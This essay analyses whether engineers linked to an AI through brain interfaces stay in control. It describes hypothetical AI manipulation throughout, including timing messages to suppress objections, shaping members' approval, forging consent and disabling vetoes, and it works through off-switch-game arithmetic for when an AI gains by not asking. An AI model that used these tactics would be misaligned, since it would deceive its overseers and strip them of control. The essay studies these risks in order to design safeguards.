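Speech decoders already fill gaps with likely words. An AI with write access could send its guess back to the person whose thought it was completing. An engineer who felt only a vague unease about the river substation might receive "the basement is flooded" and believe she had been about to think it. In one advanced version of the plan in *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, the translator learns to convert messages into "whatever each mind is asking for". Depending on how engineers measured that, they could reward the translator for messages that suit the receiver instead of messages faithful to the sender.

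To change her mood, the AI wouldn't have to touch the plan at all. It could make her slightly calmer while she reviewed it.

The AI could control what members learn about each other without sending a false message. Suppose Ana and Ben both doubt the plan, but each will object only if someone else has doubts too. The AI promptly tells each of them which colleagues agree with the plan, but passes on the other's doubt a minute too late, so neither objects. A rule that any two objections stop a step would not help, because nobody has formally objected. This works through an ordinary screen, so any AI that summarises a team's messages could do it today.

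### Whose action was it?

Members could report interference if they could feel it. Experiments suggest that BCI users' sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions, depends heavily on whether the result looks right.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues had 15 people move a cursor in the direction shown by an arrow, left or right, by imagining that they were clasping one hand. After each attempt, participants said whether they had felt in control. In the first group of eight, they said yes 84% of the time when the cursor followed their brain activity without added delay, but only 20 to 34% of the time when the researchers reversed its direction. Across both groups, participants still said they had felt in control on 39% of the trials in which the cursor moved at random instead of following their brain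 activity, although individuals varied widely.

Their answers depended on whether the cursor went where the arrow pointed. When it moved the right way somewhere between 62% and 68% of the time, people were as likely as not to say they were in control. How accurately the decoder read them explained almost none of the remaining variation. So if an AI guessed what an engineer wanted and did it, she would probably feel she had done it herself. That is harmless when the guess is right, but less so when the AI reaches her goal by a route she would have rejected.

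Added delays of up to a second made no detectable difference to the feeling of control in the second group, which had seven people. The group was small, but if the result holds, a system would have time to alter a command before carrying it out.

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) used a robotic hand that pressed a key when people imagined moving their own hand. Their first study included 27 of the 30 people recruited. Poor control of the robotic hand seemed to weaken people's sense of agency, but the missing sensation of a moving hand did not. People who controlled the robotic hand better also felt more strongly that it belonged to them.

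Users notice when an interface works badly. All seven people in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, a study of a consumer EEG headset, reported only partial or low control, and one was "just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it". In the interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, people felt responsible for an output when it matched what they had in mind. A smoother interface would therefore probably make members less suspicious of the output, including the parts the AI had supplied.

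People can also be led to believe they didn't do something they did. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants tapped a pad to trigger a tone, thinking that a partner behind a curtain, either a person or a computer, could trigger it too. The participant always triggered the tone, but people believed false feedback about who had caused it. An AI that told a linked group whose objection had stopped a step might therefore be wrong without anyone noticing, including the person who had objected.

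These experiments changed only what people saw. Stimulating the brain directly has produced both kinds of experience, depending on the area stimulated. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating the supplementary motor areas during brain surgery can produce an urge to move, or a movement that the patient identifies as their own. Stimulating the primary motor cortex can produce movements that feel imposed from outside.

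Hildt (2015), in *What will this do to me and my brain?*, adds that variety makes outside signals harder to recognise. If a link can do only one thing, such as twitch the left forefinger, its user will soon realise the link is responsible. If it could produce five or ten different movements, Hildt doubts that people could still tell. The same would apply to emotions and memories. This is a thought experiment rather than a finding, but it suggests that the more useful a link becomes, the harder its effects are to recognise.

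### Mood, psychosis and the sense of self

Deep brain stimulation is the clearest evidence that electrical current in the brain can change how a person feels. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* lists changes in mood and thinking among possible side effects of constant stimulation for movement disorders. Adaptive stimulation for depression deliberately acts on mood-related circuits, and according to the essay, no practical obstacle prevents going from that to nudging a person's decisions.

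Doctors have also reported impulsive behaviour, such as reckless gambling, in some Parkinson's patients after surgery. Researchers disagree about how often stimulation is the cause. Some Parkinson's drugs can cause compulsive gambling by themselves, doctors often reduce the dose after the operation, and the disease itself affects mood, so simply comparing patients before and after surgery can't isolate the effect of stimulation. Even the best-supported cases involve broad changes such as elation or impulsiveness, and offer no evidence that stimulation can install a particular opinion about a substation. But nobody was trying to produce these side effects, and a system that searched for useful changes in mood might find them more often.

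Nobody has tested such a system on healthy people, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* instead describes a simulation by MIT Media Lab researchers, in which a language model stood in for the person and a second program read and altered the model's internal activity. According to the project's code page, *Simulating neural Integration*, the stand-in was a small Llama model given 20 roles, half deceptive and half honest. The program pushed the model's activity along a direction associated with deception, either to reinforce or to oppose the tendency it detected, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7.

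The researchers found that badly aimed steering degraded performance more than well-aimed steering improved it, and they conclude that the risks of misaligned stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of aligned stimulation. This is weak evidence about brains, because a model that already performs its role well has much more room to get worse than to improve, and the same imbalance could appear in almost any system that works. The simulation is more useful as an easy way to test designs before anyone is connected.

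Psychiatrists recognise the belief that an outside force is putting thoughts into one's head as a symptom of psychosis. For someone with a write link, the belief might be true. If a member reported it, a doctor would need the device's records to tell whether it was a symptom or an accurate report.

The telepathy post gives odds that imply a 40% chance of psychosis, and it proposes filtering out raw sensations and movement commands. The surgical evidence on imposed movements supports that choice. But signals that feel imposed are also the easiest to recognise as coming from outside. Filtering them out makes the link more comfortable, but leaves mostly messages that members are likely to mistake for their own thoughts.

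A language model might make a member's confusion worse. *SimAI* (2026), a paper on simulating chatbot users, includes a chatbot's reply to someone who felt they were receiving communication in their mind. The chatbot elaborated on the idea and suggested that the boundary between the interface and the user's internal processing might be adapting, "perhaps as a result of prolonged synchronization". One excerpt can't show how often this happens, but users would find such a reply much harder to dismiss if the AI could actually reach their brains.

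Hildt thinks transferred memories would threaten people's sense of identity, because people could not tell them from their own. In her nearest example, Deadwyler and colleagues derived patterns from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, of rats trained on a task. They used these patterns to stimulate untrained rats, which then did better at the task. Hildt contrasts her concern with European guidelines for transplanting fetal brain tissue into Parkinson's patients. The guidelines allowed only loose cells or fragments, to rule out the transfer of a donor's individual characteristics, even though such a transfer was very unlikely. A link that carried memories would be designed to transfer such characteristics.

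She sees no comparable problem in an experiment by Grau and colleagues, who sent words such as "hola" from one person to another as coded flashes of light. The receivers knew a message was coming and had to decipher it, so they could hardly mistake it for their own thought. Transmission was also extremely slow.

### Stimulation compared with talking

One argument that write access is especially dangerous is that people have defences against speech but none against stimulation. A listener knows that someone is talking, can ask what the speaker wants, and can check the claims later. Stimulation may change a person's brain activity without any sign of who caused it.

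The argument is right that stimulation can bypass the usual reasons for suspicion, although the imposed movements show that people aren't always fooled. People seem to have better defences against being read than against being written to. In a brain-scanning study by Tang and colleagues, cited in *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, participants could disrupt a language decoder by deliberately thinking about something else. Nobody has shown a similar way to block the effects of a pulse once it has arrived.

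But people are less able to resist words than the argument implies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity from a £1 bonus.

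The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

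Present brain stimulation can deliver far less information than text. A typical conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes and had six replies, so the AI would have written roughly 1,800 words. In the same time, BrainNet's magnetic coil, at one pulse every eight seconds, could have delivered about 105 bits, or about 20 words at one bit per letter. In 2026, an AI could change the engineers' minds much more effectively by writing to them on a screen.

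The comparison leaves open what happens when an AI can use both text and brain stimulation. A pulse would only need to make someone less anxious, since the text could make the argument. A read-only implant could also help by showing the AI which sentence had caused doubt, so that it could choose the next one accordingly. Nobody has tested either combination. If the number of claims is what persuades people, knowing their reactions might add less than expected.

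The experiments also don't show that text can change people permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they didn't detect an effect on a new decision after about four and a half months. But these people had usually spent minutes with the AI on each issue, while a linked engineer might spend every working day with it.

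### One translator and five brains

When one person's judgement goes wrong, colleagues often notice. A shared translator model could remove that protection because a fault in it would reach every member. Suppose each of five engineers has a separate translator with a 2% chance of a fault that makes its user too trusting, and the faults are independent. The chance that at least three of the engineers become too trusting is about 1 in 13,000. If they share one translator with the same 2% chance of a fault, the chance that all five become too trusting is 1 in 50.

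In practice, separate translators would not be fully independent, since the same company would probably train them on similar data. A single model is also easier to inspect and repair. But its failures affect everyone in the group, and members who check with each other may find that they agree and become more confident in the error.

The same group may also have lost its usual ways of noticing a change in someone. Colleagues notice a flat voice, an unusual choice of words or a joke that doesn't come. If members deal with each other mainly through the translator, it could remove these signs even if nobody asked it to deceive. An engineer who had become oddly compliant would then seem to the others simply to agree with them.

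Occasionally talking aloud would restore some of those signs. It would also help the group notice when the translator favours one member. If the translator always makes Ben's doubts sound hesitant, the other four may discount him for months before someone hears him say the same thing firmly in person.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Engineers give up almost nothing by using read-only links for now, because stimulation is still much slower than a screen. They would lose more if stimulation improved, because a read-only group could never use a translator that writes directly to the brain or an exocortex that supplies memories. Read access also carries some risk by itself. Bindra found that the internal data of EEG models trained for another task could be used to identify the person 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. An AI that reads more than it needs could use the extra data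 to choose more persuasive words.

If members accept write access, they can still control when they send and receive, as Hildt and the telepathy post both propose. Each deliberate choice takes time, so members would lose some of the real-time cooperation they wanted. The control is also only as reliable as the software behind it. If the AI ran the decoder that detected consent, it could register consent a member hadn't given, and if it could make her more willing to receive, it could lead her to consent.

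Manufacturers could also limit the stimulation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes a range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths approved in advance, with clinical review whenever the device goes outside that range. Doctors could return to a saved version of the model they had already validated. The FDA already requires manufacturers to specify which parameters of a learning algorithm may change automatically and which need new authorisation. These limits would make a device slower to adapt to its user and leave it fewer patterns for sending messages. They would reduce medical harm, but like Bindra's certificate, they restrict the size of a signal and not its meaning, so a gentle flicker that falsely signals to Ana that Ben agrees would pass every test.

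Messages that the receiver has to decipher, like the coded flashes, would deal with part of that problem. They could still be false, but a member would know that they came from outside. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest also limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed. Both measures would protect judgement by slowing communication.

Devices also need ordinary security, including encrypted connections and a hardware switch that cuts stimulation without going through the AI. These measures would leave the devices almost as useful, though updates and remote repairs would be slightly slower.

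Unlinked periods would let members reconsider a decision without the AI. A group that disconnected for one hour of an eight-hour shift would lose an eighth of its linked time, and that loss would matter more during a storm. It isn't clear how long a break would have to be. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation and again months later, so their results don't show whether a night's sleep is enough. Brain changes learned through weeks of stimulation might not fade at the same rate as the effects of an argument.

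A sixth engineer who never joins the link could provide a comparison. She would need her own access to the maps, weather data and crew rosters, since an AI that chose what she saw could mislead her too. She would record her decisions before hearing the group's. If the linked engineers approved 90% of steps and she approved 80%, it would take about 200 decisions on each side to have a good chance of telling the gap from luck. Even then, she might just be cautious by nature, or the link might have given the others information she lacked. Comparing her with the group for a few months before anyone connected would help show whether she was already more cautious. Someone would have to inspect the basements to check whether the others had better information.

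## Whether the humans remain the controlling party

An engineer outside the link could help show whether the link had changed how the other five decide, but not whether their decisions still made any difference. The AI could ignore their judgement even if it remained excellent.

### What counts as control

In automated warfare, the usual way to keep control is to require a human operator somewhere in the process. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why critics think this is too weak. The operator often has little time and incomplete information, depends on how the system presents it, and tends to accept whatever the system proposes.

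Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a stricter standard with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They developed it for autonomous weapons but think it applies more widely.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so it would act differently if those reasons were different. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies illustrates how a system can perform well without tracking the right thing. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. An AI could have an equally misleading record with a linked group. It might do what the members want for months only because they happen to want what it was going to do anyway.

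Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commander answers for it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. A linked group could end up the same way, with the AI company's staff in the programmers' position and the members in the commander's. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the condition leaves open whether someone only has to know how the system usually behaves or needs expert knowledge of its workings. Naming a responsible person doesn't meet the condition if that person lacks the training or the means to act.

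Under this standard, the people in control can be the system's operators, its designers, or the legislators who regulate it. A shared-mind interface that followed the reasons of the company that made it could therefore be under meaningful human control even if its members controlled nothing. The members are the controlling party only if the system follows their reasons when they and the AI disagree, and if they can stop it in time.

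### Changing what the members want

A practical test is to change what the members want and see whether the system's action changes, early enough to matter.

The engineers could run this test as a series of drills. Before the link opens, a supervisor gives them a written message, chosen at random, saying that either the hospital's generator or the waterworks' pumps have failed. The AI can learn which only from the members. Suppose the hospital comes first in 90 of the 100 drills in which the members want it first, and in 85 of the 100 in which they want the waterworks first. Members who wanted the hospital first would think the system nearly always obeyed them. But changing their wishes moved the result by only 5 percentage points, so something else is deciding. If the plan does change, but only after the crews have left, the members have not influenced the repairs.

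The supervisor has to change the members' wishes from outside the link because the AI could come to agree with the members either by following their wishes or by shaping what they want through the means of influence described earlier. The drills should also look like ordinary work, in case the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test.

They should also vary the members' larger aims as well as their immediate instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send a draft, and more distant ones. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly while failing to serve the distant ones. For example, if Ana wants the next alert cleared, the AI may clear it by cancelling the inspection that would have found the flood.

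The same paper reports an argument that a system should follow the reasons that count in favour of an action, not merely those that happen to move a person. If an AI that can write to the brain makes Ana so calm that she stops caring about the basement, following her new mood doesn't keep her in control, because the basement is still flooded. Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, raise a similar doubt about commands that come from "automatic" thoughts, which the person may have little control over. A link that acted on such a thought might not be acting on the person's reasons.

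Kozlovski points out that even after someone has weighed everything, no single option may be best. The members' reasons for choosing the hospital and the waterworks, for example, might be equally strong, or too different to compare. This hardly matters for one decision, but if a third of all decisions were like this and the AI always resolved them in favour of districts with data centres, it would be steering the restoration without ever overruling anyone. A group could guard against this by tossing a coin in such cases or checking past decisions for a pattern.

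### A member who only feels in charge

Suppose Ana objects to twelve steps in a month. Each time, the AI acknowledges her objection and the plan changes, but the logs record that the AI had scheduled all twelve changes before she objected. She would probably feel in control even though her objections had no effect, since people in the cursor experiments mostly judged their control by whether the result looked right. The same thing could happen without deception if a weighted vote gave her too little weight to affect the result.

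A member who never alters an outcome may still have some control. If Ana agreed with every step for a year but could have vetoed any of them, she had control without needing to use it. In a majority vote of five, her vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly. That happens 37.5% of the time if each of them is equally likely to vote either way, and much less often on one-sided questions. She still shares control even if her vote rarely decides the result, but she has none if it could not change the result however the others voted.

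So a group needs to test each member as well as the group as a whole, and it can't rely on asking people how they feel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes pairing questionnaires with measurements of what drivers and cars do in partly automated driving. In Ana's case, a questionnaire alone would have given the wrong answer.

### The case for merging

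The forum post *We have to Upgrade* gives the argument for merging as four premises and a conclusion:

- AI with general, human-level abilities seems inevitable.
- People as they are now would lose control soon after it arrived.
- Such an AI is unlikely to go on caring about what people care about, because it would be much smarter than they are and would keep changing.
- Even if people did keep control, they aren't wise enough to use that much power, and awful people would have it too.

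The author concludes that there is no good outcome unless people become superintelligent themselves, probably by connecting with machines.

The third premise is a problem for the conclusion, because if people can't keep a much smarter AI aligned from outside, it isn't obvious why they could after connecting it to their brains. The fourth is also a problem, since merging would give awful people more power unless it made them wiser. The author recognises this and wants technology that reduces fear and heals trauma as well. But even if all four premises are true, they show at most that people need to upgrade, not that upgrading would be enough. The author also thinks people will lose control in about six years but won't be able to upgrade for about 15.

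The argument also depends on the human part of a merged system staying in charge of the AI part. The author hopes that people might become "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a part of the limbic system involved in fear, and the phrase extends Musk's picture of AI as a third layer of the brain. The cortex is far more capable than the limbic system, yet much of its activity serves the limbic system's drives for food, safety and company. If AI had the same relationship to people, it would work out how to get them what they want.

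niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system isn't best described as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. A defender could reply that this gets the roles the wrong way round. In Musk's analogy the limbic system stands for people, and the cortex, which stands for the AI, really is the more intelligent part.

That reply is fair, but the objection also works with the roles corrected. The cortex isn't a separate optimiser with its own goals either. It evolved with the limbic system in the same bodies, and neither can survive without the other. A frontier AI gets its tendencies from training somewhere else and can run without the members. The brain shows a clever part serving a simpler part that it evolved with, which is weak evidence about how a clever system added later would behave. The analogy would be closer if an AI were trained alongside one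 person from the start, much as Sotala and Valpola's exocortex would grow together with its user.

The analogy isn't entirely reassuring, because even in brains the cortex sometimes quietens the limbic system's demands instead of serving them, as when people diet or take pills to reduce appetite or anxiety. A linked group would be in the limbic system's position.

### Why an AI might remove or pacify the members

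niplav argues that an AI with its own goals can't achieve them as fully if a member can interfere with its actions or goals. Almost any goal therefore gives the AI a reason to take away that member's power. Suppose an AI pursues a result worth 100 points by its own measure, and the members would block it 20% of the time. It can expect 80 points if it leaves their veto in place and 100 if it disables the veto, so it gains by disabling the veto as long as doing so loses it fewer than 20 points.

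The AI could gain as much by making the members object less often as by disconnecting them, and it would attract less attention. The same is true of an AI that people use through a screen, but a two-way link might make pacifying them easier.

This argument assumes an AI that consistently maximises something. niplav acknowledges the assumption, and makes it because the mathematics of other kinds of AI is unsatisfactory. Real systems may be less single-minded. An AI may also need its members, for example because only they have the authority to send out crews, but that would protect them only until the AI could do without them. A stronger answer is that an AI could have a reason to let people overrule it if it was trying to serve them and knew it might be wrong about what they wanted.

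### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when that reason exists. In their model, an AI tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

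Suppose the AI plans to restore power to a line. It estimates a 60% chance that doing so is worth +10 to the engineers and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because someone is still working on the line. The table shows the possible results.

| | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts at once | +10 | −10 |
| AI asks, and the person judges correctly | +10 | 0 |
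| AI asks, and the person makes a mistake | 0 | −10 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking someone who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because that person stops the action whenever it is bad. If the person makes a mistake at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth 5 at an error rate of 10%, but only 2 at 40%. Acting at once is also worth 2, so at 40% the AI gains nothing by asking. Above 40%, even an AI that cares only about the engineers' good does better by acting without asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

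The limit gets stricter as the AI becomes more confident. If the AI thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. Asking is better only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI. An AI that is 95% sure should ask only people who are wrong less than 5% of the time, and at 99% the limit is 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be difficult to correct.

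A group can be wrong less often than one person. If five members are each wrong 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is wrong about 32% of the time. Asking them is then worth 2.8, so the AI still has a reason to wait. If they are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.7% of the time. An AI that was 95% sure would still ask them, though one that was 99% sure would not. If the link led them all to make the same mistakes, the group would do no better than one person.

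All of this depends on the members' answer carrying information about whether the action is good. Suppose the AI can shape their approval, so that they say yes with the same probability a whether the action is good or bad. Asking them is then worth 0.6 × 10 × a − 0.4 × 10 × a = 2a, which is never more than the 2 that acting at once is worth. If the AI can get approval every time, the two are worth the same. The AI would have no reason to disable the off switch, because nobody would press it. Anyone inspecting the system would find a working switch and a full record of human consent, but that consent would be no evidence that the actions were good.

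An AI that actually aimed at the engineers' good would have a reason not to shape their approval, because an honest answer from someone with a 10% error rate is worth 5 to it and a shaped answer is worth at most 2. But an AI that was rewarded for quick acceptance, like the one imagined earlier, would gain from shaping the answer. So the game shows why the right kind of AI would leave people in control, but not how to build or recognise one.

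The model also assumes that one person makes one decision, that asking her takes no time, and that the AI knows how often she makes mistakes. She has to know roughly what is good for her and act on it, and her decision has to be the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last assumption an important limitation, because an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. A neural link could be such a source, since an AI that could read the engineers' reactions directly would have less need to wait for their answer.

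Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's choices as typically unrealistic, and allows the AI to have any beliefs and the person to make any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the AI's decision depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first tells the AI what they prefer. This paper finds that if people make mistakes, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough by itself, since the AI in the example is quite uncertain and still stops asking once the error rate passes 40%.

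Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, beyond a certain point, more uncertainty makes an AI less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An AI planning repairs across a whole region would have many possible actions.

### Whether an aligned AI needs the link

If keeping control depends so much on the AI's aims, the neural link may add little. Carl Shulman objected that a merge already requires an aligned AI, and that people who had one could simply tell it what they wanted. niplav adds that they could also give feedback or inspect the AI's internal workings from a keyboard, though more slowly.

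A commenter in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* thinks the difficulty is that nobody knows how to direct an AI's thinking at a chosen aim, not that it would fail to understand what people value. An AI could understand the engineers perfectly and still pursue something else. On this view, using brain recordings to teach an AI more about human values would not address the problem.

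Advocates have a better answer where people can't be sure that their AI is aligned, since a read-only link might pick up doubts that nobody had voiced. The link might also make the AI's reasoning easier to follow as it happens. However, niplav describes how an AI that understood human psychology and the inspection tool could manipulate people without any write access, by arranging its internal workings so that the tool displayed, for example, signs that the AI was suffering from a lack of freedom. The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that a link would make an AI aligned, but weaker against using one to gather evidence.

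Even an aligned AI wouldn't necessarily leave the members in control. A commenter under *We have to Upgrade* argues that a much smarter AI that started out well disposed would keep itself that way, and adds that "Alignment is not control." Such an AI might look after the five engineers very well while deciding for itself what was good for them. They would be better off than under a hostile AI, but if they changed their minds about the hospital, the plan might stay the same.

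### Slow partners

An AI that kept its human partners might lose to one that had none. niplav expects that once AI is better than people at most of a task, people will hold the system back, because they think more slowly and someone has to translate the AI's increasingly alien ideas into human terms. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both expected the machine part of a merged mind to dwarf the biological part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition could favour minds that had given up much of what people value.

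As the AI gets faster, keeping people in the system can quickly make it much slower than the AI alone. Suppose a restoration plan takes the AI 1,000 steps at one second each, and the members spend a minute reviewing each of 50 steps. The linked system takes 4,000 seconds, four times as long as the AI would alone. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it would take 100 seconds alone, but the linked system would take 3,100, or 31 times as long. A link that made the reviews ten times faster would bring the ratio back to four, but the ratio would rise again if the AI sped up further.

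The members could save just as much time without implants by reviewing only the five steps that are hardest to reverse. That seems better than trying to keep pace, especially since a group reading the output of a thousand agents would see only 0.1% of it. But the members would have to choose the five steps themselves or check how the AI chose them.

How much the delay matters depends on the work. Crews may need hours to reach a substation and repair it, so 50 minutes of review might be reasonable if it avoids a serious mistake. In financial trading or defence against hackers, the same delay could make the system useless. One commenter under *We have to Upgrade* links to an account in which people are better at first in each field, then people working with AI, and finally AI alone. If that is right, a linked group would have an advantage only in the middle period, which would come at different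 times in different fields.

Laws requiring human approval for certain decisions could protect slower systems, as long as they also bound those systems' competitors. Without such a rule, the members could lose their role gradually, because an employer who saw that their reviews caused most of the delay could shorten the reviews a little each year. Erler and Müller expect that the risk of people becoming obsolete will strengthen the case for a genuine fusion with machines. That risk would make fusion more attractive, but the competition argument implies that fused people would eventually face the same pressure.

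### When a linked group would be in control

The members are the controlling party only if a change in their considered aims reliably changes what the system does, before the result is hard to reverse. The drills could test this. The AI company must also be unable to undo the result with an update the group hasn't accepted, or the company would have the final say.

The members have to form at least some of their judgements where the AI can't shape them, because otherwise their approval carries no information. Read-only implants would help, although an AI can still persuade people through a screen. If the implants can also write, the group would need to record its views before the link opens and compare them with what it later approves. The AI should also refer questions to the members when they are more likely than it is to be right, and someone other than the AI would have to check its estimates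 of when that is the case.

The members must be able to stop the system without the AI's cooperation, and the system needs a safe state to stop in. For the grid, this state might mean leaving the restored lines on and switching nothing else until the crews report back.

Finally, someone in the group has to understand the AI well enough to know when to use that power, and accept responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do, because they may be unable to override those systems later. They think designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A linked group would need to check before surgery, by using the same AI on ordinary screens.

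Five engineers with read-only implants could probably meet these conditions for decisions that take minutes or hours. With a two-way link, they would find it much harder to establish that their approval was their own. A team using keyboards could meet all of the conditions more easily than either group, so a linked group would need some other benefit large enough to justify the extra risk.

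## One mind or several, and who answers for what it does

Suppose the five engineers use a two-way link, and the system switches on a power line while a technician is still working on it, severely burning her. According to the logs, one engineer, Ben, produced a weak signal in favour of switching on the line. The decoder scores signals from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a proposal. Ben's signal scored 0.2, but the AI raised it to 0.7 because it fitted the AI's own plan. Under the combination rule, a proposed step goes ahead unless someone objects within five seconds. Ana, Carla and Dan did not object, and Eva had disconnected for a break.

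Who is to blame depends partly on how many agents there were. If the engineers had become a single agent, asking whether Ben or Carla switched on the line might be like asking which half of a driver's brain ran a red light. If they were still several people, each has to answer for their own part. If the AI was also an agent, it might share the blame.

### Three tests for a single mind

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, describe two ways for minds to merge. People can share experiences, so that they see or feel the same thing, or share beliefs, desires and intentions, so that they reason as one. Both kinds of unity come in degrees. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom they discuss as a critic, suggests a third test, unified action. In her view, a person is one agent for the practical reason that someone with conflicting motives and only one body has to settle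 on one plan.

Two unusual medical cases show that these tests can give conflicting results. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* describes a typical experiment, in which researchers show a word to the right half only. The patient, whose speech depends on the left half, reports seeing nothing. But the left hand, which the right half controls, picks out the matching object. The patient may make up a reason when asked to explain the choice. When researchers questioned the two halves of one boy's brain separately about his future, the right half's answer was racing driver and the left half's was draughtsman.

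Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head, and their brains are connected at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Each can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone has touched the other's body. When Tatiana eats certain foods, Krista reacts with dislike. Each twin can also move some of the other's limbs. They say they can talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this.

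The table compares these cases with an ordinary committee and with the five engineers. The entries for the engineers are guesses.

| | Shared experience | Shared beliefs and intentions | Unified action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patient | Possibly two separate streams | Partly divided | Mostly, in daily life |
| Hogan twins | In part | Apparently separate | In part |
| Committee | No | Sometimes, on official business | When it votes |
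| Engineers with read-only implants | No | Much like a committee | When the system acts |
| Engineers with a two-way link | Possibly some | Hard to tell | When the system acts |

People treat a split-brain patient as one person and the Hogans as two, although the twins may share more experience than the two halves of the patient's brain do. So shared experience doesn't settle who is to blame. If Krista moved Tatiana's hand and broke a glass, their parents would want to know which twin had moved it and whether she had meant to. By that standard, the engineers are several people, even if the link lets them feel some of the same things.

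Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, gives a more practical way to tell a new, larger intelligence from a collection of parts, which is to remove, add or swap parts and see whether the system still works. If another trained engineer could take Ana's place immediately and the group worked as well as before, the group would be more like a committee. If nobody could replace her without months of retraining, and the other four could no longer do their own jobs properly, there would be a better case for calling the five one mind. But a football team can also play badly after losing a player, so this test can't settle the matter either.

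### Acting together without meaning to

Most theories of joint action require people to intend to act together. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) summarises a well-known version by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Two people jointly intend to paint a house, for example, if each intends that they paint it together, because both have this intention and by following plans that fit together, and both know all this about each other. The engineers jointly intended to restore the region's power, but the logs contain no evidence that they jointly intended to switch on that particular line.

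Lyreskog and colleagues think such theories will fail for linked brains. Their main example is the experiment in which three monkeys moved one virtual arm. None of the monkeys knew the others existed, so they can't have intended to cooperate, yet they seem to have solved the task together. People in a large network might likewise fail to recognise a decision as their own even though it came from their combined brain activity. In *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us*, a short summary of the paper, Lyreskog adds that participants may not know whether they are working with a person or a computer.

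A defender of Bratman could reply that the monkeys didn't act together. Each tried to move an arm, and a computer averaged the results. If the arm had hit someone, the people who set up the averaging would have been responsible. This seems the better reading of the monkey experiment, and probably of the accident too. But it is less convincing for people who have worked through a two-way link for years and can no longer tell which of them first had an idea.

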